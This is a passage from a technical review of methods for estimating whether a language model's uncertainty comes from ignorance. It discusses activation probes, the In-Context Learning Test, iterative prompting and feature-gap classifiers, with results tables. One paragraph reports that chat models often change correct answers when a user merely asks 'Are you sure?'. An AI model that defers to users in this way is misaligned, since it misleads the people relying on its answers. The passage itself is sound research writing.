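A probe could score well on Wikipedia by learning patterns specific to Wikipedia. Articles about people, for instance, usually open with a name and a date of birth in brackets, and a probe might recognise only that pattern. Balancing the classes by the preceding token doesn't rule this out, because the label can still be predicted from pairs of words or longer phrases. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore tested the Wikipedia probes, without further training, on code, Stack Exchange posts and proceedings of the European Parliament.

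The table shows the AUC of linear probes trained on Wikipedia.

| Test text | LLaMA 7B and 65B, final layer | LLaMA 7B and 65B, middle layer | Pythia 1.4B and 12B, final layer | Pythia 1.4B and 12B, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| European Parliament | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

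For the LLaMA pair, the entropy threshold scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on all four kinds of text, so the probes learned something that applies beyond Wikipedia. The European Parliament figures are the least reliable, because that dataset is much smaller and its results varied more between probes.

Ahdritz and colleagues describe the probes as performing nearly as well outside their training distribution. That is fair for Stack Exchange but overstates the results for code, where the AUC drops from 0.93 to 0.79. Results on the Pile, which contains a lot of code, suggest that code isn't inherently too hard to classify. Using final-layer activations, a linear probe trained on the Pile reached 0.93 on that dataset, while one trained on Wikipedia reached 0.76. (The Wikipedia probe was trained on the 30B model's labels, but this makes very little difference, as the next comparison shows.) Much of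 what a probe learns therefore seems to be specific to its training text.

Changing the large model affects a probe's performance much less than changing the text does, on both code and Wikipedia. A linear probe trained on labels from the 30B model had an AUC of 0.74 when tested on code with labels from LLaMA 65B, compared with 0.73 for a probe trained on the 65B labels.

### Without the gap between classes

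Removing borderline tokens raises all of these scores, but a probe would have to handle those tokens in real use. When Ahdritz and colleagues used a single cutoff instead of the gap, the AUC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell to between 0.80 and 0.85, depending on the kind of probe, the layer and the cutoff. The best entropy threshold scored 0.54 to 0.58. Moving the cutoff from 1 bit to 0.5 or 0.2 bits made little difference.

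Most of the drop comes from tokens near the cutoff. Two tokens with large-model entropies of 0.95 and 1.05 bits get opposite labels although they barely differ, and the probes were right only about half the time on such tokens. When the researchers tested one probe trained without a gap on data with a gap, its AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.89 and its accuracy from 76% to 84%. The lower scores without a gap therefore come mainly from dividing a continuous quantity into two classes, and they don't cast doubt on the results for clear cases.

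### What the probes might be reading

Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that language models have internal representations of different types of uncertainty. In the strongest version of this claim, the small model would compute something like a signal that marks a gap in its own knowledge, and the probe would detect that signal. One less impressive explanation is that the probe might recognise the sort of text in which large models tend to be confident.

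In the Oppenheimer passage, the small model's guesses for the supervisor's name were all first names, while its guesses for the second "to" were two other short function words and a full stop. Someone who knew no physics could tell from the guesses alone that the first case probably has one right answer and the second has several. Even if the small model did not represent its own ignorance, a probe could do the same by learning that uncertainty among names usually comes from ignorance and uncertainty among prepositions usually means that several words would fit.

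This matters most for the final layer. LLaMA 7B computes the probabilities of 32,000 tokens from a final activation of only 4,096 numbers, so the probabilities almost completely determine the activation (apart from its overall scale, which the model normalises away). A final-layer probe can therefore use little except the small model's own next-token distribution. Its AUC of 0.88 on Wikipedia shows that the identity of the likely tokens is very informative about the larger model's confidence, even when the entropy is not. It isn't evidence that the small model has knowledge it leaves out of its predictions.

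The invented and recorded coin tosses both lead to a prediction of 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so a final-layer probe would have almost nothing to distinguish them by. A middle layer may still represent whether the text is a story or a match report. This could explain why middle layers gave better results for LLaMA, particularly on unfamiliar text such as the parliamentary proceedings, where the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.81. Ahdritz and colleagues don't offer an explanation. For Pythia, the middle layer was better by one point on Wikipedia and worse by eight points on code.

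The first-layer results weaken the case for an internal flag. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on each layer of Pythia 1.4B and found that the first already contained enough information to separate the classes. By then the model has combined information from the tokens in the context but done little other processing, and it seems too early for it to have tried and failed to retrieve a fact. A probe at this layer is more likely to be using surface cues, such as the words that usually come before a date. Ahdritz and colleagues treat the first-layer score as a loose upper bound on what shallow cues can achieve. On that view, only the improvement from the first layer to the later ones is evidence for anything deeper, and that improvement is much smaller than the gap between 0.54 and 0.93.

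Ahdritz and colleagues also trained probes on the final layer of several earlier versions of the small Pythia model, which its developers had saved during training and released. For the version saved after 9,000 of 143,000 training steps, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.91 on Wikipedia, higher than the 0.86 for the finished model. The early version's probe did worse than the finished model's on code (0.57 compared with 0.75) and Stack Exchange (0.69 compared with 0.80).

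| Pythia 1.4B, linear probe on the final layer | After 9,000 steps | After 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| European Parliament | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Code | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The researchers suggest that a worse small model is uncertain about more tokens that are obviously predictable, which makes the Wikipedia task easier. A high score on familiar text is therefore weak evidence of how well a model represents its ignorance. The improvement on code and Stack Exchange, however, suggests that the part of the signal that carries over to new text develops as the model learns.

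Ahdritz and colleagues think training may produce such a signal because it helps with prediction, even though nobody rewards the model for identifying gaps in its knowledge. Copying an answer from earlier in the text is a good strategy when the next token is a fact, but an earlier choice is a weaker guide when the next token is a free choice. A model that distinguishes the two situations can make better use of its context.

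They also consider the objection that, if such a signal existed, training on human feedback would already have taught chat models to use it. They reply that this training depends on people noticing particular errors, so it doesn't generally reward the model for holding back whenever it is uncertain, especially on subjects the human raters can't check.

Which explanation is right matters less to someone who only wants a warning. If a probe detects that the next token should be a particular name, and the small model's entropy shows that the model can't identify which one, together they indicate ignorance. But the surface-cue explanation predicts more failures on unfamiliar kinds of text, and the drop on code fits that prediction.

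### Ordinary proportions of tokens

Epistemic-like tokens are much rarer in ordinary text than in the balanced data, so a classifier that looks accurate on the balanced data can be wrong about most of the tokens it flags in real use.

Suppose that 100 out of 2,000 tokens are epistemic-like and that a probe is right about 85% of each class, which is roughly the accuracy of the linear probe for LLaMA 7B and 65B. It finds 85 of the 100, but it also flags 285 of the other 1,900. Only 23% of its warnings are correct. (The share of 100 in 2,000 is invented.)

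Ahdritz and colleagues tested the realistic case by training probes to predict the large model's entropy as a number, on Wikipedia tokens in the band from 2 to 3 bits, without balancing the classes. The nonlinear probe had a mean squared error of 0.29. The linear probe, at 0.37, was hardly better than using the small model's entropy as the prediction, which gave 0.39.

A predicted entropy below 1 bit then counted as a warning. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of epistemic-like tokens that receive one. The nonlinear probe had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.14. For every 100 tokens on which the large model's entropy was below 1 bit, the probe flagged 14 and raised 6 false alarms on other tokens.

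The low recall is partly due to how the probe was trained. A probe trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible values. If a certain kind of token has a 40% chance of a large-model entropy of 0 and a 60% chance of 2.4 bits, the best prediction is 1.44 bits, which is too high to trigger a warning for any of these tokens. Most predictions stay high because high values are far more common in the band.

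The researchers tried two remedies. They showed the probe the rare low-entropy tokens more often, and they added a penalty for predicting too low a value, to prevent a flood of false alarms. With x as the prediction, y as the large model's real entropy, and α as an adjustable constant, the loss became:

(x − y)² + α · max(y − x, 0)²

The table shows the results for warnings below 1 bit. The last two columns convert precision and recall into counts per 100 epistemic-like tokens.

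| Probe | Precision | Recall | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 0.70 | 0.14 | 14 | 6 |
| Nonlinear, with penalty | 0.74 | 0.11 | 11 | 4 |
| Nonlinear, with penalty and extra rare tokens | 0.49 | 0.27 | 27 | 28 |
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
| Linear, with penalty and extra rare tokens | 0.38 | 0.26 | 26 | 42 |

Finding nearly twice as many tokens made false alarms more than four times as common. Prediction was even harder under stricter definitions of confidence. When the predicted entropy and the large model's actual entropy both had to be below 0.2 bits, the plain nonlinear probe had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.06.

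The linear probe nearly fails here, although it reached an AUC of 0.93 on balanced data. Balancing and the gap had made that task much easier, and the probe's error on ordinary proportions shows that it can't estimate the large model's entropy with much precision. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the regressions need more work before anyone could use them.

Precision and recall measure agreement with the large model, and either could be higher or lower if we measured them against real ignorance. Some false alarms may be justified warnings, because a warning counts as an error if the large model doesn't know the answer either, as with the Yemeni sub-district's population. Other warnings may count as correct only because the large model had memorised a passage.

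With a recall of 0.14, a tool that highlights or resamples doubtful words would miss most of the small model's ignorance. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that a high-precision warning could still be useful alongside other methods for reducing falsehoods. Any such tool would also need separate probes for the other entropy bands.

### A retest with less favourable results

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues included a version of the linear probe in their 2026 experiments, training it to predict the KL divergence from a stronger reference model to the small model. This divergence is the small model's excess risk if the reference is right. They averaged the divergence over two or three similar models, but the probe read the activations of only one of them. They kept the learning rate from the 2024 experiments and used a validation set to choose when to stop training and whether to use the middle or the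 final layer.

They scored the predictions with R², which compares a predictor's squared error with the variance of the quantity it predicts:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance)

A perfect predictor scores 1, one that always predicts the average of the test data scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. For comparison, the researchers fitted a straight line that uses the small model's entropy to predict the divergence. The table shows the results for the largest model tested in each public family.

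| Small model | R² of entropy | R² of probe | Probe's squared error divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 405 million parameters | 0.265 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
| DataDecide, 598 million | 0.127 | −0.083 | 1.08 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.096 | −1.349 | 2.35 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.116 | −1.591 | 2.59 |

Entropy and the disagreement among several models both outperformed the probe in every family. For Qwen and Delphi, the probe's squared error was more than twice that of a constant guess. These results appear to contradict the 2024 findings, in which linear probes did far better than entropy.

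The probes had little training data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted them to 1,152 contexts for each public family, with another 384 for validation. At 32 contexts per passage, the fitting data came from just 36 web passages, while Ahdritz and colleagues had about 65,800 training articles before filtering. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, and the activation of a 14-billion-parameter model contains several thousand numbers. The probe therefore had more weights than training examples and could easily fit chance patterns in the 36 passages. By comparison, the straight line for entropy has only two constants to fit. The probe did worst on the two largest models, which also have the longest activations, and this is consistent with overfitting.

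The size of the failure suggests a problem with fitting. If the activations contained no information about the divergence, a well-fitted probe would learn to ignore them and score about 0. A score of −1.349 means that the probe learned patterns in the fitting data that did not hold elsewhere. The final activations also contain at least as much information as the entropy, since the model computes its probabilities from them, so a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data should do no worse than entropy.

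The comparison with entropy also differs between the two studies. In the 2024 experiments, the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits on every token, so entropy could add almost nothing as a predictor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used contexts of all entropies, where entropy is a useful predictor because a model that is already nearly certain usually has little left to learn. A probe can predict worse than entropy across all contexts and still add information within a narrow band of entropy.

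Predicting a divergence is also harder than sorting tokens into two classes. Squared error gives great weight to confident mistakes, which can have a divergence of 6 bits or more. The entropy band of the 2024 experiments excluded these cases. Pythia's reference model, MPT-30B, came from another model family with different training data, so the probe also had to predict the effect of those differences.

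For these reasons, the retest does not refute the claim that activations contain information about a larger model's confidence, but it does show that the 2024 recipe is not a low-resource way to estimate excess risk on ordinary text. Someone with labels for only about 1,500 contexts would do better to use the small model's entropy. A fairer test of the original claim would train probes to predict the divergence on hundreds of thousands of contexts and compare them with entropy within each band.

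## Prompting experiments: estimates that need no larger model

Training a probe requires labels from a larger model, and the most capable model available has no larger one. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore tried to get the same information from a single model by changing its prompt. They used a larger model only to score the results, with the same epistemic-like and aleatoric-like labels.

### The In-Context Learning Test

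Language models can pick up a fact or a task from the text in their prompt, with no change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. The In-Context Learning Test (ICLT) puts a possible answer in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and take its most likely next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, build a new prompt from the original text completed with that candidate, a marker that separates documents, and the original text again without its ending.
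3. Run the model on each new prompt and compute the entropy of its next-token prediction.
4. Keep the lowest of these entropies. If it is below a chosen threshold, classify the model's original uncertainty as epistemic-like.

The table continues the made-up example of the lake, using probabilities that Ahdritz and colleagues invented to illustrate the method. Entropies are in bits.

| Hint placed before "Vänern is the largest lake in __" | Sweden | Norway | Europe | Entropy |
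|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden. | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Vänern is the largest lake in Norway. | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Vänern is the largest lake in Europe. | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.57 |

The lowest entropy is 0.57 bits, well below the original 1.52, so the test would classify this uncertainty as ignorance. The false hint about Norway works just as well as the true one about Sweden, because the test detects whether an answer in the prompt can sway the model, whether or not that answer is right.

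A hint should have much less effect on "Sweden has beautiful __". If an earlier text says that Sweden has beautiful landscapes, another text can still praise its lakes, so a good predictor should barely change its probabilities.

The separator matters because developers pack unrelated documents into one context during training, with separators between them. Two documents that state the same fact will usually agree, but two writers who describe Sweden choose their words independently. A model that has learned this pattern should copy the hint from across the separator when the next token is a fact and mostly ignore it when the next token is a free choice.

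### Artificial questions

Ahdritz and colleagues first checked whether a transformer can learn to copy selectively. They trained a model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions made of bits. The first bit gave the type of question, the next bits identified it, and the final bit was the answer. For "epistemic" questions, they drew the answer at random once and kept it fixed, so a model could memorise it. For "aleatoric" questions, they drew a new answer every time the question appeared. Each training sequence contained several answered questions before the target question. These occasionally included the target question itself, so copying sometimes helped the model predict the answer.

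After training, the model gave the two answers roughly equal probability on unfamiliar questions of both types. The researchers then inserted a copy of the question with an answer before each question. The model's prediction shifted to the supplied answer on epistemic questions, whether or not that answer was correct, but did not change on aleatoric questions.

The hint separated the two types of question, which no score computed from the original prediction could do, because both types had produced the same 50/50 output. However, the first bit of every question indicated its type, and natural text has no such bit.

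### Results on LLaMA

For real text, Ahdritz and colleagues used the Wikipedia data from the probe experiments, with the same balancing and the same gap between the classes. They compared the ICLT with the small model's original entropy.

| Model tested | Model that supplied the labels | Entropy band | AUC of original entropy | AUC of ICLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 2 to 3 bits | 0.56 | 0.71 |
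| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 3 to 4 bits | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 2 to 3 bits | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 3 to 4 bits | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 2 to 3 bits | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The ICLT beats entropy in every row and needs no training beyond choosing a threshold. It scores far below the linear probes, which reached 0.93 or 0.94 for LLaMA 7B.

The result is weakest in the last row, where the ICLT adds only 0.06 to the AUC. This row comes closest to the test's intended use, on a strong model when few stronger ones are available. LLaMA 30B may copy less selectively than LLaMA 7B, or the labels may be harder to predict because the 30B and 65B models differ less in knowledge. A probe for this pair would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the researchers report none.

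Some of the test's errors look more like errors in the labels. One prompt was a biography of an Albanian man, Anastas Ngjela, that broke off partway through his dates of birth and death. LLaMA 30B was uncertain how it continued, so the label was aleatoric-like, and the ICLT was marked wrong for attributing the uncertainty to a lack of knowledge, even though a date of death is a fact. Ahdritz and colleagues observe that the test often fails where the large model also lacks knowledge. Other errors can't be attributed to the labels. In a sentence about the members elected to the state parliament of Anhalt in 1924, LLaMA 30B was certain of the next word, but the test failed to identify LLaMA 7B's uncertainty as epistemic.

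### Does the hint work for the stated reason?

If models copy a hint because they treat it as new information from another document, then both the separator and the hint's content should affect whether they copy it. Ahdritz and colleagues varied both, using LLaMA 7B and the band from 2 to 3 bits.

| Version of the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard, with the marker that begins a document | 0.68 |
| Markers for both the beginning and the end of a document | 0.67 |
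| Only the marker for the end | 0.62 |
| No marker | 0.56 |
| Hint continued to the end of its sentence | 0.70 |
| Only the top candidate as a hint | 0.65 |
| Irrelevant text added between the hint and the repeated prompt | 0.64 |
| Ten random tokens as hints | 0.61 |

(The main results give 0.71 for what appears to be the standard version, so a difference of two or three points probably means little.)

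Without any marker, the test is no better than the original entropy. This fits the explanation, because selective copying improves a model's predictions only when there is a boundary between documents. A single document that repeats its own opening words will probably repeat the next word too, whether that word is a fact or a free choice, so the model predicts well by copying everything.

The random hints are harder to explain. A random token is almost never a plausible answer, yet with random hints the test keeps about two fifths of its advantage over entropy. The explanation could still hold if the model, treating a sentence as having one correct ending, might copy even an absurd one. The artificial questions give some support for this, since the model accepted wrong answers there as readily as right ones. But the score doesn't show whether this happened, because it measures only the fall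 in entropy and not whether the probability moved to the hinted token. A model that ignored a random hint and became more confident in its own first guess would get the same low score.

Simple repetition can also make a model more confident. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that once generated text starts to loop, the probabilities of its tokens rise over the first ten cycles. An equal effect at every token would lower all the entropies together and leave the AUC unchanged, so repetition can produce the results in the table only if it affects epistemic-like tokens more. This could happen without the model estimating how many answers are correct, for instance if models repeat names more readily than prepositions.

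The ICLT failed on Pythia models. On Wikipedia, with labels from Pythia 12B, it had an AUC of 0.53 or 0.54 for three smaller Pythia models, which was no better than the AUC of their original entropy and in two cases worse. On the Pile, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.61. Ahdritz and colleagues found that Pythia tends to repeat everything in its context word for word, regardless of the prompt. They suspect that the document markers are responsible, because LLaMA's vocabulary has separate markers for the beginning and end of a document, while Pythia's has only an end marker. LLaMA's score drops when the test uses only an end marker, which supports this explanation, but they did not settle the cause.

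The method failed even though the linear probe for Pythia 1.4B reached an AUC of 0.87. The model's activations contained plenty of information about the larger model's confidence, but its copying reflected almost none of it. A model's tendency to copy therefore depends partly on how its developers formatted the training data. Without a larger model for comparison, a researcher could not tell whether a new model behaves like LLaMA or like Pythia.

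Chat models have another reason to copy, which is deference to the user. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes how a question that adds no information, such as "Are you sure?", often leads a model to change its answer. It suggests that models trained to satisfy users may accept a claim because they can't refute it. The ICLT is meant to detect something close to this, but deference would also make a model copy an answer to a question it could have answered itself.

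### Iterative prompting

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) proposes a related method that works with whole answers instead of single tokens. The method samples several answers to a question, adds each one to the prompt, and asks the question again. If the second answer depends heavily on the first, the method attributes the dependence to the model's ignorance.

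Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, set out the calculation when they adapted it to computer programs. It first groups answers that have the same meaning. Let q(y₁) be the probability of a first answer and q(y₂|y₁) the probability of a second one when the first is in the prompt. Together they give the model's joint distribution over pairs:

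Q(y₁, y₂) = q(y₁) · q(y₂|y₁)

Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the distributions of the first and second answers taken separately. The score is the mutual information between them:

I = Σ Q(y₁, y₂) log₂ [Q(y₁, y₂) / (Q₁(y₁) · Q₂(y₂))]

Suppose a model gives Sweden and Norway a probability of 0.5 each, and repeats whichever answer is in the prompt 90% of the time. The four pairs then have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and the score is 0.53 bits. For "Sweden has beautiful __", a model that gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and ignores the answer in the prompt scores zero.

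The score is a lower bound on the model's error if real answers to the same question are independent of one another, so that the true distribution over pairs is P(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁) · p(y₂). Writing out the divergence of the model's pairs from the true pairs gives:

D(Q‖P) = I + D(Q₁‖p) + D(Q₂‖p)

The last two terms can't be negative, so the divergence is at least I. Any influence of the first answer on the second is an error whatever p is, because the true pairs contain none. Computing I doesn't require knowing p, but the other two terms depend on p, so the method can't measure them.

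Those missing terms include confident mistakes. A model that gives Norway a probability of 0.99, and keeps that probability whatever the prompt contains, scores zero. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either answer, so the score is low whenever predictive entropy is low. The divergence also takes the model's distribution as its first argument, the reverse of D(p‖q), so the inequality gives no direct lower bound on excess risk under log loss.

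The other weakness is the assumption about how the model behaves. According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), the method assumes that aleatoric uncertainty shows up as insensitivity to context. A model that has learned both main factions in the English Civil War might name the Parliamentarians because the prompt already mentions the Royalists, or might repeat the Royalists for the same reason. Either way, the second answer depends on the first, so the score rises even though the model has all the relevant knowledge. Pythia's tendency to repeat its context would presumably raise the score on almost every question. Even if real answers are independent of each other, a model may not treat an answer in its prompt as independent evidence unless it has learned from pairs of answers how they are related.

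The ICLT shares this weakness, though it uses the hints differently. Iterative prompting weights each hint by its probability and compares the effects of all of them, while the ICLT keeps only the hint that leaves the model most confident. Ahdritz and colleagues also considered weighted entropy and mutual information, but chose minimum entropy because the content of the hint had mattered so little.

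Other researchers' tests of iterative prompting have not been very favourable. Sharma and David tried it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. They sampled five programs for each problem, repeated the query with each program added to the prompt, and grouped programs that behaved identically. For GPT-3.5 on the easy problems, the correlation between the score and the share of tests a program passed was −0.22. The entropy of the groups, which does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, had a much stronger correlation of −0.56. Iterative prompting without the adaptations for code had a correlation of −0.02, which was not statistically significant.

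Sharma and David suggest that mutual information helped little because the problems were unambiguous and so had almost no aleatoric uncertainty to remove. That is plausible, but their calculation may also contain a mistake. Their worked example with three groups of programs gives a mutual information of 2.18, but the maximum possible is ln 3, or 1.10.

Ambiguous questions should suit the method better. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used questions such as which rock is most common in the Earth's crust, where the answer is granite for the continents and mafic rock for the ocean floor. They measured how well several uncertainty scores from Llama-3.1-8B distinguished ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. A score that responds only to ignorance should do this poorly, and iterative prompting had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.56 on three datasets. But semantic entropy, the entropy of sampled answers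 grouped by meaning, should respond to ambiguity as well, and its AUC was also low, at 0.50 to 0.56. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that iterative prompting excludes ambiguity any better than the simpler score does.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead estimated ambiguity separately and used it to correct the uncertainty score. One version trains two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for the rest, and combines them according to how ambiguous a question seems. They report that accounting for ambiguity improved the ranking of answers by more than 10 points out of 100 for some uncertainty scores. On one of the three datasets, a middle layer of the model identified ambiguous questions with an AUC of 0.73, far better than any of the uncertainty scores. On the other two, it reached 0.60 and 0.56, about the same as the best score.

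Repeated prompting is also slow, since every candidate answer requires another run of the model. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) looks for a signal that needs only one run, in models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the next token and the model's parameters, the Bayesian measure of disagreement among plausible parameter settings. A trained network is only one such setting, so a signal taken from its experts is an indirect substitute for that measure.

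### The same model with an ideal prompt

In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) use the same model with a better prompt as the reference, instead of a larger model. They start from the usual split of cross-entropy into the entropy of the true distribution and the model's divergence from it. The true distribution is unknown, so they replace it with the model's own output given s*, the sequence of tokens that brings the output closest to the true distribution on average over all inputs. They call the model prompted with s* the ideal model. It has the same weights as the original and differs only in its activations.

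Nobody can find s*, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Bakman and colleagues instead derive a limit on the divergence. Let h be the final-layer activation of the actual model, h* that of the ideal model, and W the matrix that turns either one into a score for every token. Then, in nats:

D(ideal‖actual) ≤ 2 · ‖W‖ · ‖h* − h‖

To see why, let δ be the largest difference in any token's score between the two prompts. The log-probability of a token is its score minus the logarithm of a sum over all the scores. Both terms change by at most δ, so no log-probability changes by more than 2δ. The divergence is an average of such changes, so it can't exceed 2δ either. δ is at most ‖W‖ times the distance between the activations.

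The inequality implies that if the activations are close, the predictions must be close. But the predictions can also be nearly identical when the activations are far apart, because a model can represent many things about a text that have no effect on the next token.

The distance is still unknown because it includes h*. Bakman and colleagues treat activations as sums of features, directions that each correspond to a meaningful property, and write the distance as a sum of gaps between the ideal and actual amounts of each feature. They guess that gaps in three features matter when a model answers questions about a document it has been given: relying on the document instead of memory, understanding the document, and honesty.

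To find the direction for each feature, they run the model twice with contrasting prompts and take the main direction in which the activations differ:

| Feature | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the document | Look at the context | Use your own knowledge |
| Understanding | The document with the correct answer added | The document alone |
| Honesty | Be honest | Be a liar |

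For each new answer, the method measures how strongly the activations point in each of the three directions. It also needs the ideal amount of each feature, which Bakman and colleagues fit to data rather than derive from the theory. They assume that the ideal amount is a fixed multiple of the actual amount, and they choose the three multiples that best predict whether the model's answers are correct. In practice the method is a small classifier of right and wrong answers with three inputs, and it never computes the distance to an ideally prompted model.

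They tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: Qasper, about scientific papers; HotpotQA, which requires combining passages from Wikipedia; and NarrativeQA, about long stories. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves from discarding the least trusted answers. Discarding at random scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 100. The last column shows the best of the eleven competing methods on HotpotQA and of the ten on each of the other two datasets.

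| Model | Dataset | Feature gaps | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qasper | 64.9 | 59.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 66.6 | 53.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | NarrativeQA | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Qasper | 59.7 | 54.9 |
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | 54.2 | 53.2 |
| Mistral 7B | NarrativeQA | 38.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qasper | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NarrativeQA | 51.0 | 48.5 |

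Feature gaps perform better in six of the nine comparisons and tie in one. Bakman and colleagues attribute Mistral's bad result to the length of the stories, 13.3% of which don't fit in its context window. The method is also fast, because it requires no extra runs of the model once the directions are known.

The method has a good record of catching wrong answers, but this is weak evidence for the theory. Three random directions, fitted in the same way, scored 34.5 on Qasper for LLaMA, more than half the score of the chosen features. The understanding feature alone did as well as all three features together on HotpotQA, at 66.8, while reliance on the document scored −16.9 on NarrativeQA, worse than discarding at random. We would expect more consistent results if the three features measured a distance from the ideal model.

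The method also needs 256 questions with known answers. With 64, the score on Qasper fell from 58.5 to 41.1 for Qwen, although it hardly changed for LLaMA. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference answer. The method therefore relies on reference answers and a separate model to judge correctness, instead of using a larger model as a standard for the true distribution.

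### Can a prompt supply a missing fact?

Bakman and colleagues defend their reference model by arguing that a prompt acts like additional training. They also cite a proof that, for any computable function, there is a transformer and a prompt that together compute it. But the proof doesn't show that the model being studied is such a transformer. Even a model that could compute any function would still need to get someone's birthday from its training data or the prompt.

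The ideal prompt has to be the same for every input, which limits how much information it can give the model. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 contains at most about 17,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes. It could list a few hundred facts at most, so any other knowledge the model uses must already be in its weights.

If a model never learned which country Vänern is in, the ideally prompted version will probably still give Sweden 0.4, Norway 0.4 and Europe 0.2. The divergence between the two versions is then zero, and the method would treat all 1.52 bits of entropy as aleatoric, although the excess risk is 1.32 bits. If instead the model learned the fact but rarely retrieves it, the ideal prompt might raise Sweden to 0.8 and leave 0.1 each for the others. The divergence is then 0.50 bits, so the prompt reveals some of the ignorance, but well below the full excess risk. A larger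 model from the same family might at least have retained facts that the smaller one lost, while the same model under another prompt is still missing them.

Using a different prompt for each question would remove the limit, but the prompt could then contain the answer. Every factual question would count as reducible, and the comparison would no longer depend on what the model had learned. The contrast for understanding comes close to this, since one of its two prompts includes the correct answer.

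A fixed prompt can remove the uncertainty that comes from how a task is presented. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of epistemic uncertainty. They describe a method that tries several templates for the same task and keeps the one whose outputs have the highest mutual information with the inputs, which tends to improve the model's performance. In question answering from a document, the facts are already in the prompt, so presentation and attention to the text may account for most errors. The ideally prompted model is therefore a more reasonable standard for the datasets Bakman and colleagues chose than for questions a model must answer from memory, although they present the derivation as valid for any task.

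Examples in a prompt can also add new information. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) considers a model that learns a task from question-and-answer pairs in its context. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the part of the risk that further pairs would remove, and gives a lower bound that becomes tighter when the additional questions resemble the one being asked. The ICLT and iterative prompting use the extreme case, where the additional question is the same one. Their additional answer comes from the model itself, so it can show that the model would accept that answer but adds no new information about the world.

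## Repeated answers: what can be proved when a question is answered more than once

A second answer adds information about the world if it comes from the same source as the first, not from the model. With two such answers per context, we can distinguish the two models that both give heads a probability of 0.5. Two reporters covering the same final will report the same toss, while two novelists independently continuing the same scene will agree only half the time.

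The table gives the probability of each pair of answers. The last column is the intermediate case, in which half of the contexts lead to heads 90% of the time and the other half to tails 90% of the time.

| | Invented tosses | Recorded tosses | Intermediate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
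| P(heads, heads) − P(heads)² | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

To see what the last row measures, let θ be the true probability of heads in one context. Two independent answers are both heads with probability θ². Averaging over all the contexts that the model treats alike gives:

P(heads, heads) − P(heads)² = E[θ²] − E[θ]² = Var(θ)

A calibrated model predicts E[θ], so this variance is the average squared distance between its prediction and the truth. Single answers reveal only E[θ].

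One matching pair proves nothing, because novelists inventing a toss also agree half the time. But if ten different scenes all produce matching pairs, the tosses are probably not invented, since independent coin flips would all match only about once in a thousand tries. The evidence builds up across contexts, so two answers to each are enough.

### Training a model on pairs

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turn this calculation into a training method. They train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, one after the other. The model can use the first answer when it predicts the second, which they call cheating. The first answer can help only if the model doesn't already predict the true distribution of answers.

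Write q(y) for the model's probability of y as the first answer, and q(y|y) for its probability of y as the second answer when y was also the first. The estimated variance of the true probability is:

V(y) = q(y) · (q(y|y) − q(y))

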